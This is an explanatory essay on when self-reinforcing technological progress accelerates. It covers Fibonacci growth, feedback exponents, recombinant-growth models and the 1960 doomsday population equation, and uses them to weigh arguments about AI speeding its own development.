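# Compounding and linear progress: when technology that builds on itself speeds up, and whether AI does

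## Linear, Fibonacci, exponential and faster growth

Technology compounds when earlier advances help people make later ones. Engineers design computer chips on computers, and AI companies use their current models to write code for the next generation. Both are feedback loops, in which the output of one round becomes an input to the next. A feedback loop can make steady progress speed up, and much of the argument about the future of AI is over whether this will happen when AI systems help build their successors. The answer depends on how much each round adds to the next and how long each round takes.

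Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, observed in *The compute explosion is the technological story of our time* (2026), an essay for MIT Technology Review, that two hours of walking cover twice the distance of one, and that people who apply this intuition to AI go badly wrong. By his figures, the computation used to train a leading model has risen from about 10¹⁴ operations in 2010, when he began work on AI, to more than 10²⁶ today. That is a trillionfold increase, or roughly forty doublings in sixteen years, about one every five months. This growth is clearly not linear, but nonlinear growth takes many forms, and for AI the differences among those forms matter more than their contrast with linear growth.

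### Counting and the Fibonacci sequence

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, as in counting (1, 2, 3, 4), so the size of the next step doesn't depend on the number already reached. In the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55), each term is the sum of the two before it. Because new terms are made from old ones, the sequence is a convenient toy model of technology that builds on itself, in which old inventions serve as parts of new ones. *The mathematical structure of innovation* (2019) calls this process technological recursion.

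| Step | Counting | Gain on the previous step | Fibonacci | Gain on the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 (11.1%) | 55 | 21 (61.8%) |
| 20 | 20 | 1 (5.3%) | 6,765 | 2,584 (61.8%) |
| 30 | 30 | 1 (3.4%) | 832,040 | 317,811 (61.8%) |

At step 10 the Fibonacci number is between five and six times the count, and at step 30 it is more than 27,000 times as large. The amount added at each step is also a Fibonacci number. For example, the step from 34 to 55 adds 21, the term before 34. The gains therefore grow as fast as the sequence does.

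The percentages behave differently. Over the first few steps they jump about (0, 100, 50, 67, 60, 62.5) and then they settle at 61.8. To see why, suppose that far along the sequence each term is g times the one before. A term is then g² times the term two places back, and the addition rule becomes

g² = g + 1.

The positive solution is g = (1 + √5)/2, about 1.618, which is called the golden ratio. The negative solution, about −0.618, accounts for the early wobble. The exact formula for the nth term is (1.618ⁿ − (−0.618)ⁿ)/√5, where the decimals stand for the two exact solutions. The second power changes sign at every step and shrinks towards zero, so the first comes to determine the growth. The choice of starting numbers hardly matters. Starting with 3 and 2 instead of 1 and 1 gives 5, 7, 12, 19, 31, 50, and the ratio still approaches 1.618.

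After its first few terms, the Fibonacci sequence grows by a factor of about 1.618 per step, so it doubles about every 1.44 steps (log 2 / log 1.618), whether at step 10 or step 10,000. Growth with a constant doubling time is exponential, so the sequence grows like a savings account that earns about 61.8% interest per step.

### Rabbits that wait a month

Leonardo of Pisa, later called Fibonacci, introduced the sequence to European readers in 1202 with a puzzle about breeding rabbits. Indian scholars of verse had found it centuries earlier by counting the ways to fill a line with long and short syllables. *Labeled Fibonacci Trees* (2014) reduces the puzzle to two rules. At each time step, an adult female survives and bears one juvenile female, and a juvenile survives and becomes an adult.

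If juveniles did not have to grow up before breeding, every female would bear young every month. The population would double monthly, and one female would become 4,096 after a year. With the wait, one adult female becomes 377. Fibonacci growth is doubling slowed by a one-step wait for maturity. The addition rule follows because the rabbits alive this month are all those alive last month, plus one newborn for each rabbit alive two months ago, since only those are old enough to have bred. In the long run, adults make up 61.8 per cent of the population and each adds one newcomer a month, so the population grows by 61.8 per cent a month.

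If juveniles have to wait two months instead of one, the rule becomes x(n) = x(n−1) + x(n−3). Starting from three ones, it produces 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 13, 19. The thirtieth term is 39,865, less than a twentieth of the Fibonacci figure. The growth factor g now satisfies g³ = g² + 1, so it is about 1.466, and longer waits lower it further.

| Wait before breeding | Rule | Growth per step | Doubling time in steps |
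|---|---|---|---|
| None | x(n) = x(n−1) + x(n−1) | 100% | 1.00 |
| One step | x(n) = x(n−1) + x(n−2) | 61.8% | 1.44 |
| Two steps | x(n) = x(n−1) + x(n−3) | 46.6% | 1.81 |
| Nine steps | x(n) = x(n−1) + x(n−10) | 19.7% | 3.85 |

Even a nine-step wait does not quite quadruple the doubling time, because the older rabbits keep breeding while the young ones mature. Growth is exponential in every row of the table. The pattern is familiar from population biology. *Exact Solution of an Evolutionary Model without Ageing*, which follows a population divided by age, derives a family of generalised Fibonacci rules. In the simplest of them, the ratio of successive terms tends to 1.618.

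In technology, the wait is the delay between making something and using it to make other things. For example, a new chip has to go into machines before anyone can use it to design the next chip. Such a delay slows growth, and a long one slows it a lot, but a fixed delay doesn't stop growth from compounding or make the percentage growth rate rise.

### Two meanings of acceleration

The main lesson of the Fibonacci sequence is that growth can accelerate in one sense but not in another. People say progress is accelerating when each year brings a bigger gain than the last, but also when the percentage growth rate is rising, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Fibonacci growth, like every exponential curve, accelerates only in the first sense, which is enough to make it faster than linear. Growth that accelerates in the second, stronger sense is super-exponential, and only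 this kind will eventually overtake every exponential curve, however high its growth rate.

The philosopher Toby Ord gives an example of faster-than-exponential growth in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In his example, a measure of AI capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the pattern continued for ten months, the measure would grow to about 67 times its original size, compared with 2.6 times at a steady 10 per cent a month. The two patterns would be hard to tell apart on a chart of the first two or three months, given ordinary measurement error.

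A third possibility, a one-time speed-up, gets confused with both. Suppose AI assistance makes research ten times as fast, but progress otherwise follows the course it would have taken. The percentage growth rate jumps once and then stays at its new level. Ord points out that this alone would pack a decade of progress into each year and bring many of the dangers people fear from runaway AI progress, even though the curve keeps its basic shape. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), treats the one-time jump and a continuing rise in the growth rate as separate questions. It first argues that, shortly after AI takes over AI research, automated researchers could outnumber leading human ones by orders of magnitude, and that progress would be much faster as a result. It then uses a simple economic model to ask whether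 progress would accelerate further. Someone could consistently accept that the initial jump would happen and reject the further acceleration.

### Feedback that produces a straight line

It would be easy to conclude that anything built out of its own earlier results must grow at least exponentially. That is wrong, and a small change to the Fibonacci rule is enough to show it. Take

x(n) = x(n−1) + x(n−2)/n,

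with x(0) = 2 and x(1) = 3. Then x(2) = 3 + 2/2 = 4, x(3) = 4 + 3/3 = 5, and x(4) = 5 + 4/4 = 6. The sequence carries on in this way for ever: 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7. It is counting, and on the page nobody could distinguish it from counting, although each new term is still made from the two terms before it.

The sequence is still recursive, but the older term now contributes only half of itself, then a third, then a quarter. That term grows just fast enough to offset its shrinking share, so each step adds the same amount. The linear growth doesn't depend on the starting numbers. From 1 and 1, the same rule gives gains that settle at about 0.37 per step, which is a straight line with a gentler slope. Economists speak of diminishing returns when each extra unit of input adds less than the one before. If returns diminish enough, a loop doesn't produce exponential growth, even when every product goes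 back into making the next.

The rabbits can behave similarly. If each female bears only one daughter in her life, births never become more frequent, and a population that starts with one adult grows by one rabbit every two months. If each female bears two daughters, in successive months, the population grows by about 32 per cent a month. Rabbits produce more rabbits in both cases, so the difference in growth comes from the number of daughters each female bears.

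So the shape of progress depends on how much a better system adds to the rate at which people and machines make further improvements, and on whether that contribution shrinks as the technology advances. We can't predict the shape just from knowing that AI now helps to build AI, or that computers help to design computers.

### The feedback exponent

Economists and AI researchers often put that question into a single equation:

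dA/dt = kAᵖ.

A is the level of the technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it is improving, and the constant k sets the general pace. The feedback exponent p measures how strongly the technology feeds back into its own progress, so doubling the level multiplies the speed of improvement by 2ᵖ. (Ord and several economists write the exponent as r.) Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kAᵖ⁻¹. As A rises, this rate falls if p is below 1, stays constant if p equals 1, and rises if p is above 1.

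The table shows the growth of five technologies that all start at A = 1 with k = 0.1, so each initially grows at 10 per cent a year.

| p | Growth | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 15 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 | twice as long as the last |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 1.56 | 2.10 | 3.06 | 4 | 6.25 | 1.41 times as long |
| 1 | Exponential | 1.65 | 2.46 | 4.48 | 7.39 | 20.1 | equally long |
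| 1.5 | Singular | 1.78 | 3.31 | 16 | no finite value | – | 0.71 times as long |
| 2 | Singular | 2 | 10 | – | – | – | half as long |

When p is below 0, the gains shrink over time because progress makes further progress harder. At p = 0 the level doesn't affect the speed, as with someone walking at a steady pace. Between 0 and 1 there is feedback and the yearly gains grow, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Quadratic growth, for example, has p = ½. It is faster than linear growth, but any exponential eventually overtakes it. The Fibonacci sequence corresponds to p = 1, because each step adds about the same fraction of the current level.

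When p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, as the last column shows. With p = 2 the first doubling takes five years, the next two and a half, and the next one and a quarter. Infinitely many such doublings fit into ten years, so the curve passes every finite level before year 10, which is why this is called singular growth. With p = 1.5 the date is year 20. As a forecast this would be absurd, and Ord doubts that anybody in the field intends it as one. The more modest claim is that a curve of this type might describe some stretch of real progress better than an exponential does, until something outside the equation takes over.

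It would be hard to measure p from the first years of the table. After five years, the slowest of the five technologies stands at 1.5 and the fastest at 2. Exact measurements would show that gap, but measurements of AI capability are rough. More fundamentally, Ord argues that even a reliable estimate of the returns over some range of A is little guide to the range above it, where returns could fall off or improve. He would count a measured exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosive process and one below 1 as limited evidence against it, and I think the table supports him.

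In this equation, every super-exponential curve has a singularity, meaning that it reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is a result of using a power of A. If the rate of improvement is A × log A, the percentage growth rate rises without limit, but the curve is finite at every date. The same is true of his pattern of 10, 20, 30 per cent. A loop that runs in steps of fixed length, like the rabbits, also stays finite at every date, whatever the exponent. For example, the rule x(n+1) = x(n) + x(n)² is the stepwise version of p = 2, and starting from 1 it gives 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The number of digits roughly doubles at each step, but every term is finite. Such a model can reach a singularity only if the steps shrink towards zero length.

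All this assumes that people agree on how to measure A, and for AI they do not. The choice of measure can change which kind of growth we see. The Fibonacci numbers grow exponentially, but their number of digits grows linearly, by one about every 4.8 steps. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings on the standard Elo scale have risen roughly linearly over time. Elo is logarithmic, so 400 extra points multiply a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. Measured by those odds, the same programs have improved exponentially, and it is hard to see a fact that would make one description right and the other wrong. Singular growth is less sensitive to the choice, because if a quantity goes to infinity by some date, so does its logarithm.

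### What the Fibonacci comparison leaves out

In the Fibonacci sequence an old term never loses its power to contribute. Research is less obliging. Ord describes two ways in which returns diminish, both from a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Researchers who work at the same time step on each other's toes, so that twice as many of them produce less than twice as much. And they fish out the pool: the easy ideas go first and later ones cost more effort. In symbols,

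dA/dt = δLᵠA¹⁻ᵝ,

where L is the number of researchers, δ their productivity, φ (at most 1) allows for the crowding, and β (above 0) for the harder ideas. Hold the number of researchers fixed, and this is the earlier equation with p = 1 − β. The exponent is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential.

Many technologies have nevertheless improved by a fairly steady percentage for decades. This is puzzling under the simple equation, which produces steady percentage growth only if p equals exactly 1, a condition economists call a knife-edge. Outside inputs could explain it. Suppose φ = 1 and β = ½. With a fixed number of researchers, the technology follows the quadratic row of the table. If the number of researchers instead grows by 4 per cent a year, the technology settles into growth of 8 per cent a year, because its percentage growth rate is proportional to L/√A and stays constant only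 if √A keeps pace with L. The technology then improves exponentially even though its own feedback is much too weak to sustain exponential growth. If the number of researchers stopped growing, the curve would bend towards the quadratic. A steady exponential trend is therefore poor evidence that a technology is compounding on itself, since the trend may depend on a growing supply of researchers from outside the loop.

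Suleyman's trillionfold increase is a trend of that sort. It measures computation, which AI companies obtain by buying and building machines. OKdiario's *La reflexión de Mustafa Suleyman, jefe de la IA de Microsoft*, a Spanish newspaper's report on the essay, lists the causes he gives for the recent part of the rise: Nvidia's processors went from 312 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 2,250 trillion, memory now delivers data faster, and new links allow hundreds of thousands of processors to work as one machine. A training job that took eight processors 167 minutes in 2020 takes less than four minutes on current equipment. He also says the leading laboratories increase their computing capacity about fourfold each year. These gains come from chip manufacturing and capital spending, and we cannot tell from the growth rate alone how much, if anything, AI contributed to them.

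The steps of the Fibonacci sequence are also all equally long, but the generation time of a real loop, the time one full round takes, can change. If rounds shortened from a year to six months while growth stayed at 61.8 per cent a round, annual growth would rise from 61.8 to 162 per cent. Longer rounds would lower annual growth.

The Fibonacci model also assumes that the rabbits never run out of grass. To show how suddenly exponential growth can reach a limit, the physicist Albert Bartlett used the example of bacteria that double every minute in a bottle and fill it at noon. At five minutes to noon, the bottle is still 97 per cent empty. A bottle four times the size would fill only two minutes later. Toback (2026) applied this example to AI in *The AI Bottle* and asked where AI's growth might reach a limit.

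Real growth usually slows before it hits the glass. The standard description multiplies the exponential rule by a braking factor,

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K),

where K is the ceiling. The result is an S-shaped curve, close to exponential at first and flat at the end. When A has reached 3 per cent of the ceiling, the percentage growth rate is only 3 per cent below where it began, so that growth of 10 per cent a year has become growth of 9.7. No ordinary set of data would reveal a change that small. Five doublings later, at the original pace, the technology would be pressing against its limit. Super-exponential growth can run into a ceiling in the same way, and it would use up the remaining room in less time.

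## Inventions made by combining earlier inventions

Inventors can combine old devices in more ways than the Fibonacci rule allows, because they can try joining any device to any other, and the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of devices. Arthur and Polak (2004), in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, trace radio back to such combinations. In 1912 engineers combined the triode vacuum tube with other existing parts to make an amplifier circuit. The amplifier made possible the oscillator, which generates pure waves. With these and other parts, engineers could build a mixer that shifts the frequency of a signal. Transmitters, receivers and finally broadcasting followed.

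### Counting the untried pairs

The economist Martin Weitzman turned this picture into a model of economic growth. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared research to the work of an agricultural station that crosses existing plant varieties to get better ones. A stock of A ideas contains A(A − 1)/2 pairs, but researchers have already tried some of them, and those hold nothing new. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, restate his rule for the number of fresh candidates as

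H(t) = C(A(t)) − C(A(t−1)),

where C(A) is the number of pairs among A ideas. (The rule also works for combinations of three or more.) So a pair counts only if at least one of its members is new.

Suppose that every new pair of ideas yields one more useful idea. Two ideas form one pair, which yields a third idea. Three ideas form three pairs, two of them new, which brings the total to five ideas. Five ideas form ten pairs, seven of them new, which brings the total to twelve.

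| Step | Ideas | Fresh pairs | Growth over the next step | Fibonacci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 67% | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 140% | 5 |
| 3 | 12 | 56 | 467% | 8 |
| 4 | 68 | 2,212 | 3,253% | 13 |
| 5 | 2,280 | 2,595,782 | 113,850% | 21 |

The two sequences are identical for three terms. After that, each term in the ideas column is roughly half the square of the one before, so growth is super-exponential and the number of digits about doubles at every step.

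Most real pairs of ideas are useless. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through a case with 100 ideas in which 1 per cent of pairs are useful. The first 4,950 pairs yield 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are new, and these yield 61 more ideas, for a total of 210. The next four rounds bring the total to 319, 607, 1,939 and 18,889. The growth could pass for exponential in the first few periods, but it then becomes much faster than exponential.

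Under Weitzman's counting rule, a lower success rate can prevent the explosion, not just postpone it. If 0.4 per cent of pairs are useful, the same 100 ideas grow to about 120, then 128, 133 and 135, and the total never reaches 138. Each new idea can pair with every existing one, so on average it leads to a number of further ideas equal to the success rate times the size of the stock. At 1 per cent and about 125 ideas, that number is 1.25, and each batch of new ideas is bigger than the last. At 0.4 per cent and about 120 ideas, it is roughly a half, so the batches shrink and invention eventually stops, even though there are thousands of possible pairs.

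### From possible ideas to developed ones

A fresh pair is only a candidate. Someone has to work on it before anybody knows whether it is any good, and that costs money. In Weitzman's model the chance that a candidate succeeds depends on how much researchers spend on it, with diminishing returns. If π is that chance and R is the total research budget, the number of useful new ideas in a period is

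H × π(R/H).

Suppose π, the chance of success when researchers spend x on a candidate, is x/(1 + x), and the budget is 100. With 10 candidates, researchers get about 9 useful ideas, and the main limit is the number of candidates. With 100 candidates they get 50, with 10,000 they get 99, and with a million they get 99.99. By then, doubling the number of candidates adds almost no useful ideas, while doubling the budget doubles the number of useful ideas.

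A growing economy always ends up in this second situation because the supply of candidates grows faster than everything else. Useful ideas then arrive in proportion to research spending. Research spending is a share of the economy's output, and output depends on capital and useful ideas, so useful ideas feed back into research, but with a feedback exponent of 1. Weitzman assumed that society spends a constant share of output on research and found that growth settles at a constant percentage rate. Tsur and Zemel let the share vary, solved for the best policy, and found the same long-run result. In their version, however, an economy that starts with too little capital for its stock of knowledge eventually stops doing research and stagnates.

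So a model that starts from 2, 3, 5, 12, 68 ends in steady exponential growth, as 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 does. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth lies less in our ability to generate new ideas than in our ability to process them into usable form. The steady exponential assumes that the research cost of one more useful idea approaches a constant as candidates become abundant. If that cost rose as technology advanced, growth would slow down, and if it kept falling, growth would speed up. The number of combinations doesn't determine whether the cost rises, falls or levels off.

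### Logic circuits made from logic circuits

Weitzman's model counts ideas without specifying any of them. Arthur and Polak built a computer simulation that combines specific technologies and tests the results. The technologies are logic circuits, which turn patterns of ones and zeros into other patterns. They suit the purpose because a computer can check exactly what a circuit does.

Most runs began with a single component, a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both its inputs are 1. At each step the program picked up to twelve existing components, wired them together at random and compared the result with a list of useful functions, such as negation, comparing two numbers, and adding numbers of up to eight bits. It kept a circuit that came closer to one of these functions than any existing circuit did, or that did the same job with fewer components. Each circuit it kept became a component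 for later combinations and replaced the circuit it had beaten wherever that circuit was in use.

Within 250,000 steps, different runs produced circuits that add two four-bit numbers, test two four-bit numbers for equality, and much else. When Arthur and Polak shortened the list to functions that help with addition, the program built an eight-bit adder within 64,000 steps. Luck alone could not have produced this adder, because a circuit with 16 inputs and 9 outputs can behave in more than 10¹⁷⁷⁵⁵⁴ different ways, and only one of those is eight-bit addition.

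The program reached its difficult goals by first building simpler circuits that were useful in themselves. One of these was the full adder, which adds two bits and a carried digit. Engineers can combine full adders to make adders of any length. When Arthur and Polak removed the full adder from their short list of goals but kept the others, the program failed to find even a two-bit adder in a million steps. It had never accumulated the necessary building blocks, and it had only a tiny chance of assembling a whole adder from smaller parts in one jump. The goals also had to be related. When Arthur and Polak used random functions as the difficult goals, the program often could not reach them, and random functions also made poor stepping stones.

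This is good evidence that combination can build complicated things out of very little, provided that the intermediate steps are useful in themselves. It is much weaker evidence for acceleration. Inventions did come in clusters: once the program had a circuit for OR, versions with three, four and five inputs soon followed. But better circuits also made older ones obsolete, so the number in use sometimes fell, and the network never became large. Pursuing many goals also slowed the program, and some runs with the full list of goals needed more than 675,000 steps to produce a four-bit adder. The experimenters had also written down in advance which functions would be useful, whereas inventors don't usually have such a list.

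### The adjacent possible

The biologist Stuart Kauffman calls the things that are one step away from what already exists the "adjacent possible". He and several colleagues have put the notion into an equation that drops Weitzman's restriction to combinations of a fixed size. As Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, write it, the number of objects M changes by the rule

M(t+1) = M(t)(1 − μ) + Σ αᵢ C(M(t), i).

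Here C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i objects out of M, αᵢ is the fraction of those choices that produce something new in one step, and μ is the fraction of existing objects that disappear. The sum runs over combinations of two objects, three objects and so on, up to all M.

If every combination works and nothing disappears, two objects become 3, then 7, then 127, then about 10³⁸. The equation double counts some objects because it creates them again at every step. Cortês and colleagues correct for that and get 2, 3, 6, 59 and about 6 × 10¹⁷, so the growth is still explosive.

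When few combinations work, M grows slowly at first and then suddenly speeds up. Starting from two objects with a success fraction of 1 per cent, M grows slowly for dozens of steps and then passes ten billion at step 85. With a fraction of 0.01 per cent, the wait is 7,800 steps. The change is sudden because a new object can replace an old one in any existing combination, which at least doubles the number of options. The second new object therefore takes at most half as long to arrive as the first, and the third at most a quarter as long. All the waiting times together add up to no more than twice the first one.

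Losses can prevent the explosion, but only if they are large enough at the start. In the 1 per cent case, the threshold is a loss of 0.5 per cent of objects per step. Losses of 0.1 per cent delay the explosion from step 85 to step 94, and losses of 1 per cent prevent it. In *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019) replaced the fixed rule with one in which objects appear and vanish by chance. They proved that such a population is certain either to explode or to die out. In one of their examples, with ten initial items and no losses, the explosion comes after about 242 units of time on average, with a standard deviation of 12.

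Cortês and colleagues also studied a variant in which people mostly improve single objects and rarely combine them. The number of objects grows almost perfectly exponentially until it reaches about 17, then shoots up without warning as combinations begin to drive most of the growth. If technology followed this equation, centuries of steady growth would be no evidence against a coming explosion. This also makes the theory hard to test, because steady growth would not be evidence against the theory either.

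The main evidence for the equation comes from economic history. In *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) fitted a version of it to world output from AD 1 to 2015. They allowed combinations of at most four goods, started with 50 or 88 kinds of goods, and kept the probability of success fixed throughout. They then used the number of kinds of goods as the level of technology in a standard formula for output, alongside capital and labour. The simulated curves have the right shape, a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise. Koppl and colleagues conclude that the Industrial Revolution needs no special cause, because enough tinkering was bound to produce it eventually. In a later book, *Explaining Technology*, Koppl, Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues (2023) also tested the model on US patents filed between 1835 and 2010, and they say it accounts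 for patent citations and the growing complexity of tools.

The model's fit to output is less impressive than it looks, because the model needs nine parameters and Koppl and colleagues chose their values to match the curve. They also took population from the historical record instead of deriving it. World population rose roughly fortyfold over the period, and by their output formula that alone multiplies output by about 12. Diamond (2026), in *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps*, calls the model a curve-fitting exercise and objects that it can't explain why the Industrial Revolution came first in England. Koppl and colleagues had already argued in 2018 that the time and place were largely accidents, and that rulers who seize inventors' goods lower the probability of success, which delays the take-off without preventing it. Diamond replies that bad enough institutions could push that probability to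 zero.

I think a more serious difficulty is that the equation gives every combination the same chance at every step, including combinations that people tried and abandoned long ago. Because it never rules a combination out, even a very small probability can guarantee an eventual explosion, which makes that explosion a shaky basis for forecasts. Under Weitzman's rule, each pair gets only one chance, so a low success rate can halt invention, as it did with the 100 ideas above. Actual technology is probably somewhere in between, since some failed combinations become workable when a better part comes along. Old parts may also drop out of use, and *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) mentions work in which ageing prevents a singularity in some cases.

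### Would cheap search change the result?

The number of possible combinations can grow much faster than the quality of the best one. Suppose the value of a recipe is a random draw from an exponential distribution, in which poor recipes are common and each further step up in quality is rarer by the same factor. The best of n recipes is then expected to be about ln n + 0.58 times as good as the average one. Ten ingredients make about a thousand recipes, and the best is about 7.5 times as good as the average. Twenty make about a million, and the best is about 14.4 times as good as the average, so a thousandfold increase in recipes does not quite double the quality of the best one.

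The economist Charles Jones built a growth theory on this fact. His paper *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022) shows that when the number of recipes tried grows combinatorially, the economy can still grow at an ordinary exponential rate, because very good recipes are rare enough to offset the increase. An earlier version of the paper also makes the testable prediction that the number of good new ideas should grow exponentially.

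Patents give some idea of how the supply of good combinations changes. In *Inventing by combining pre-existing technologies*, Clancy (2018) used 13,517 patent classes as components and followed 10,000 sets of three through more than eighty years of US patents. There are about 412 billion possible sets of three, too many for anyone to work through. In his model, inventors use up the best combinations, but they also learn from each success which components go well together, and this opens up new combinations. The second effect needs a supply of new connections. In *Combinations of technology in US patents, 1926–2009*, Clancy (2018) found that US patents have made fewer and fewer novel connections since the 1950s. The stock of components grew throughout that time, so a shortage of possible combinations can't explain the decline. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes a similar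 puzzle for the whole economy, where the number of researchers has risen greatly over recent decades while productivity growth has been historically weak.

Economists who have extended Weitzman's model to AI answer that these limits reflect how much effort human search takes. AI can go through candidates much faster than people can, and generative AI may also suggest new ways of representing a problem. The argument is strongest when AI makes the search more accurate. If one candidate in a hundred works and an AI system can pick out a group in which one in ten works, researchers need a tenth as many trials for each success, which saves expensive laboratory work as well as thinking. AI could also enlarge the research effort itself, since Eth and Davidson expect that automated researchers could greatly outnumber human ones.

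Both could matter a great deal, but the gain from better selection is limited. A success rate of 1 per cent can rise at most a hundredfold, and after that every trial succeeds and the cost of the trials limits the rate of invention. Faster generation of candidates helps even less. If coming up with candidates accounts for 30 per cent of the cost of a working invention, making that part free gives only 43 per cent more inventions for the same money. A system that learns from past successes will also be most reliable close to them, where Clancy's inventors have already been searching. And the circuit experiment suggests that cheap trials aren't enough by themselves. Arthur and Polak's program could test a circuit exactly and at almost no cost, but it still failed to produce a two-bit adder when a useful intermediate step was missing.

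Suppose that AI permanently cuts the cost of developing a useful idea to a tenth in Weitzman's model. By Tsur and Zemel's formulas, if capital earns a third of income, the long-run return on capital rises by a factor of 10^(2/3), or about 4.6, so a return of 6 per cent becomes about 28 per cent. The growth rate jumps once, by at least the same factor.

The growth rate can keep rising only if some assumption in the model changes, most likely the fixed supply of labour. If machines could do all the work, and the economy built more of them as it grew, then doubling the capital, the ideas and the machine workers together would multiply output by about 3.2. The feedback exponent would be about 1.67, well within the range for singular growth, as long as useful ideas didn't take more resources to develop. Clancy, in *What if we could automate invention?*, considers the prospect of automated invention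 at a time when scientific and technological progress seems to be getting harder and population growth is slowing. Besides a large number of untried combinations, an explosion of invention from AI would therefore require machines to take over the work of developing and testing them, and the resources needed for that work not to increase too quickly.

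## World population and output: a feedback loop that accelerated and then stopped

Weitzman's economy settles into steady exponential growth partly because its labour supply is fixed. For most of history, however, the labour supply grew as technology improved, because better farming fed more people and some of them improved farming further. World population is the best-known case in which such a feedback loop may have produced super-exponential growth, and over thousands of years.

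### The doomsday equation

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published an article with the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, had collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The curve that fitted them best was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)⁰·⁹⁹,

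where N is the number of people and t is the date in years. On 13 November 2026 the bottom of the fraction reaches zero and the population becomes infinite.

Since the power is so close to 1, halving the time left roughly doubles the population. The growth rate is about 1 divided by the number of years left, so it is 1 per cent a year with a century to go, 2 per cent with fifty years and 10 per cent with ten. This is singular growth with a feedback exponent of about 2. The engineers explained it by saying that animals in a crowded space mostly compete, whereas people can talk to each other and so form a coalition against nature that gets more effective as it grows. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite.

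| Year | 1960 equation (billions) | Estimated population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 1800 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 1900 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| 2026 (1 July) | about 475 | 8.30 |

The estimates up to 1990 come from the economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). The last one is the United Nations projection, which Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives as 8,300,678,395. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) separately projects 8.2 billion for the same month. The two projections differ by about 100 million, while the equation's figure exceeds both by more than 450 billion. The doomsday date has a margin of error of about five and a half years, but moving it to 2032 and leaving the other constants unchanged would still give 31 billion people for 2026.

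The equation's failure is instructive because it had done well for so long. It fitted nineteen centuries of data and held up through three decades of new observations before going badly wrong. The date it gave also became steadily more precise. The three engineers calculated that Charlemagne, with the population figures of his own day, could have got the date right to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. If anything, the equation's predictions were low at first. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, points out that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to doomsday. Population and the curve diverged around 2000, according to *End of the world in 2026?*.

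### More people, more ideas

The 1960 equation contained no economics. Kremer added it with a model in which each link of the loop is a separate assumption.

He began with ideas. An invention costs the same to make whether a thousand people use it or a billion do. If everybody has the same chance of inventing something, then twice as many people will improve technology twice as fast. Writing A for the level of technology and g for inventiveness per person,

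growth rate of A = gN.

Output depends on technology, people and land. Land is fixed, so each extra worker has less of it to work with and adds less than the one before:

Y = A × Nᵃ, with a below 1.

The last link, which Thomas Malthus made famous, is that population grows when income per head is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below. In the long run, better technology therefore raises population rather than income per head. If land accounts for a third of output (a = ⅔), the population that a technology can support is proportional to A³, so technology that is 10 per cent better supports 33 per cent more people at the same standard of living.

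Together, these assumptions make the growth rate of population equal to gN/(1 − a). A population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate, which is the pattern von Foerster and his colleagues had found in their data.

Kremer's simplest version is generous to technology, because a constant number of people can keep improving it by a constant percentage for ever. He therefore also used the research equation of Charles Jones, in which ideas may get harder to find. To estimate its two powers, he combined the long historical pattern with modern growth of about 2 per cent a year in technology and 1 per cent in the population of the leading economies. The result was

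dA/dt = g × N¹·² × A⁰·⁴.

These powers are rough because they rest on a couple of stylised facts. With a fixed number of people, the feedback exponent is 0.4, and technology improves more slowly than an exponential. If population instead follows technology as A³, the exponent becomes 3 × 1.2 + 0.4, or 4. On these figures, growth accelerated because ideas allowed the world to support more people, who then had more ideas. Ideas did not compound fast enough by themselves to explain history.

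If technology had accelerated without help from population, matching the historical record would require a feedback exponent of about 4, and each doubling of technology would multiply its growth rate by eight. Kremer notes that technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise anywhere near eightfold.

### A million years of data and five pieces of land

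Kremer compared population with its subsequent growth rate over 37 periods, beginning a million years ago. Population growth, in per cent a year, was about 0.52 times population in billions, with an intercept close to zero. Dropping the periods before 200 BC hardly changes the slope. Average growth over long stretches also rose. By his figures, population grew by less than 0.001 per cent a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, by 0.037 per cent from then to AD 1, by 0.073 per cent from AD 1 to 1600, and by 2 per cent in the 1960s. Disasters interrupt the pattern. If every period counts equally regardless of length, the relationship loses statistical significance during the decline of Rome, after the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, and again in the early seventeenth century.

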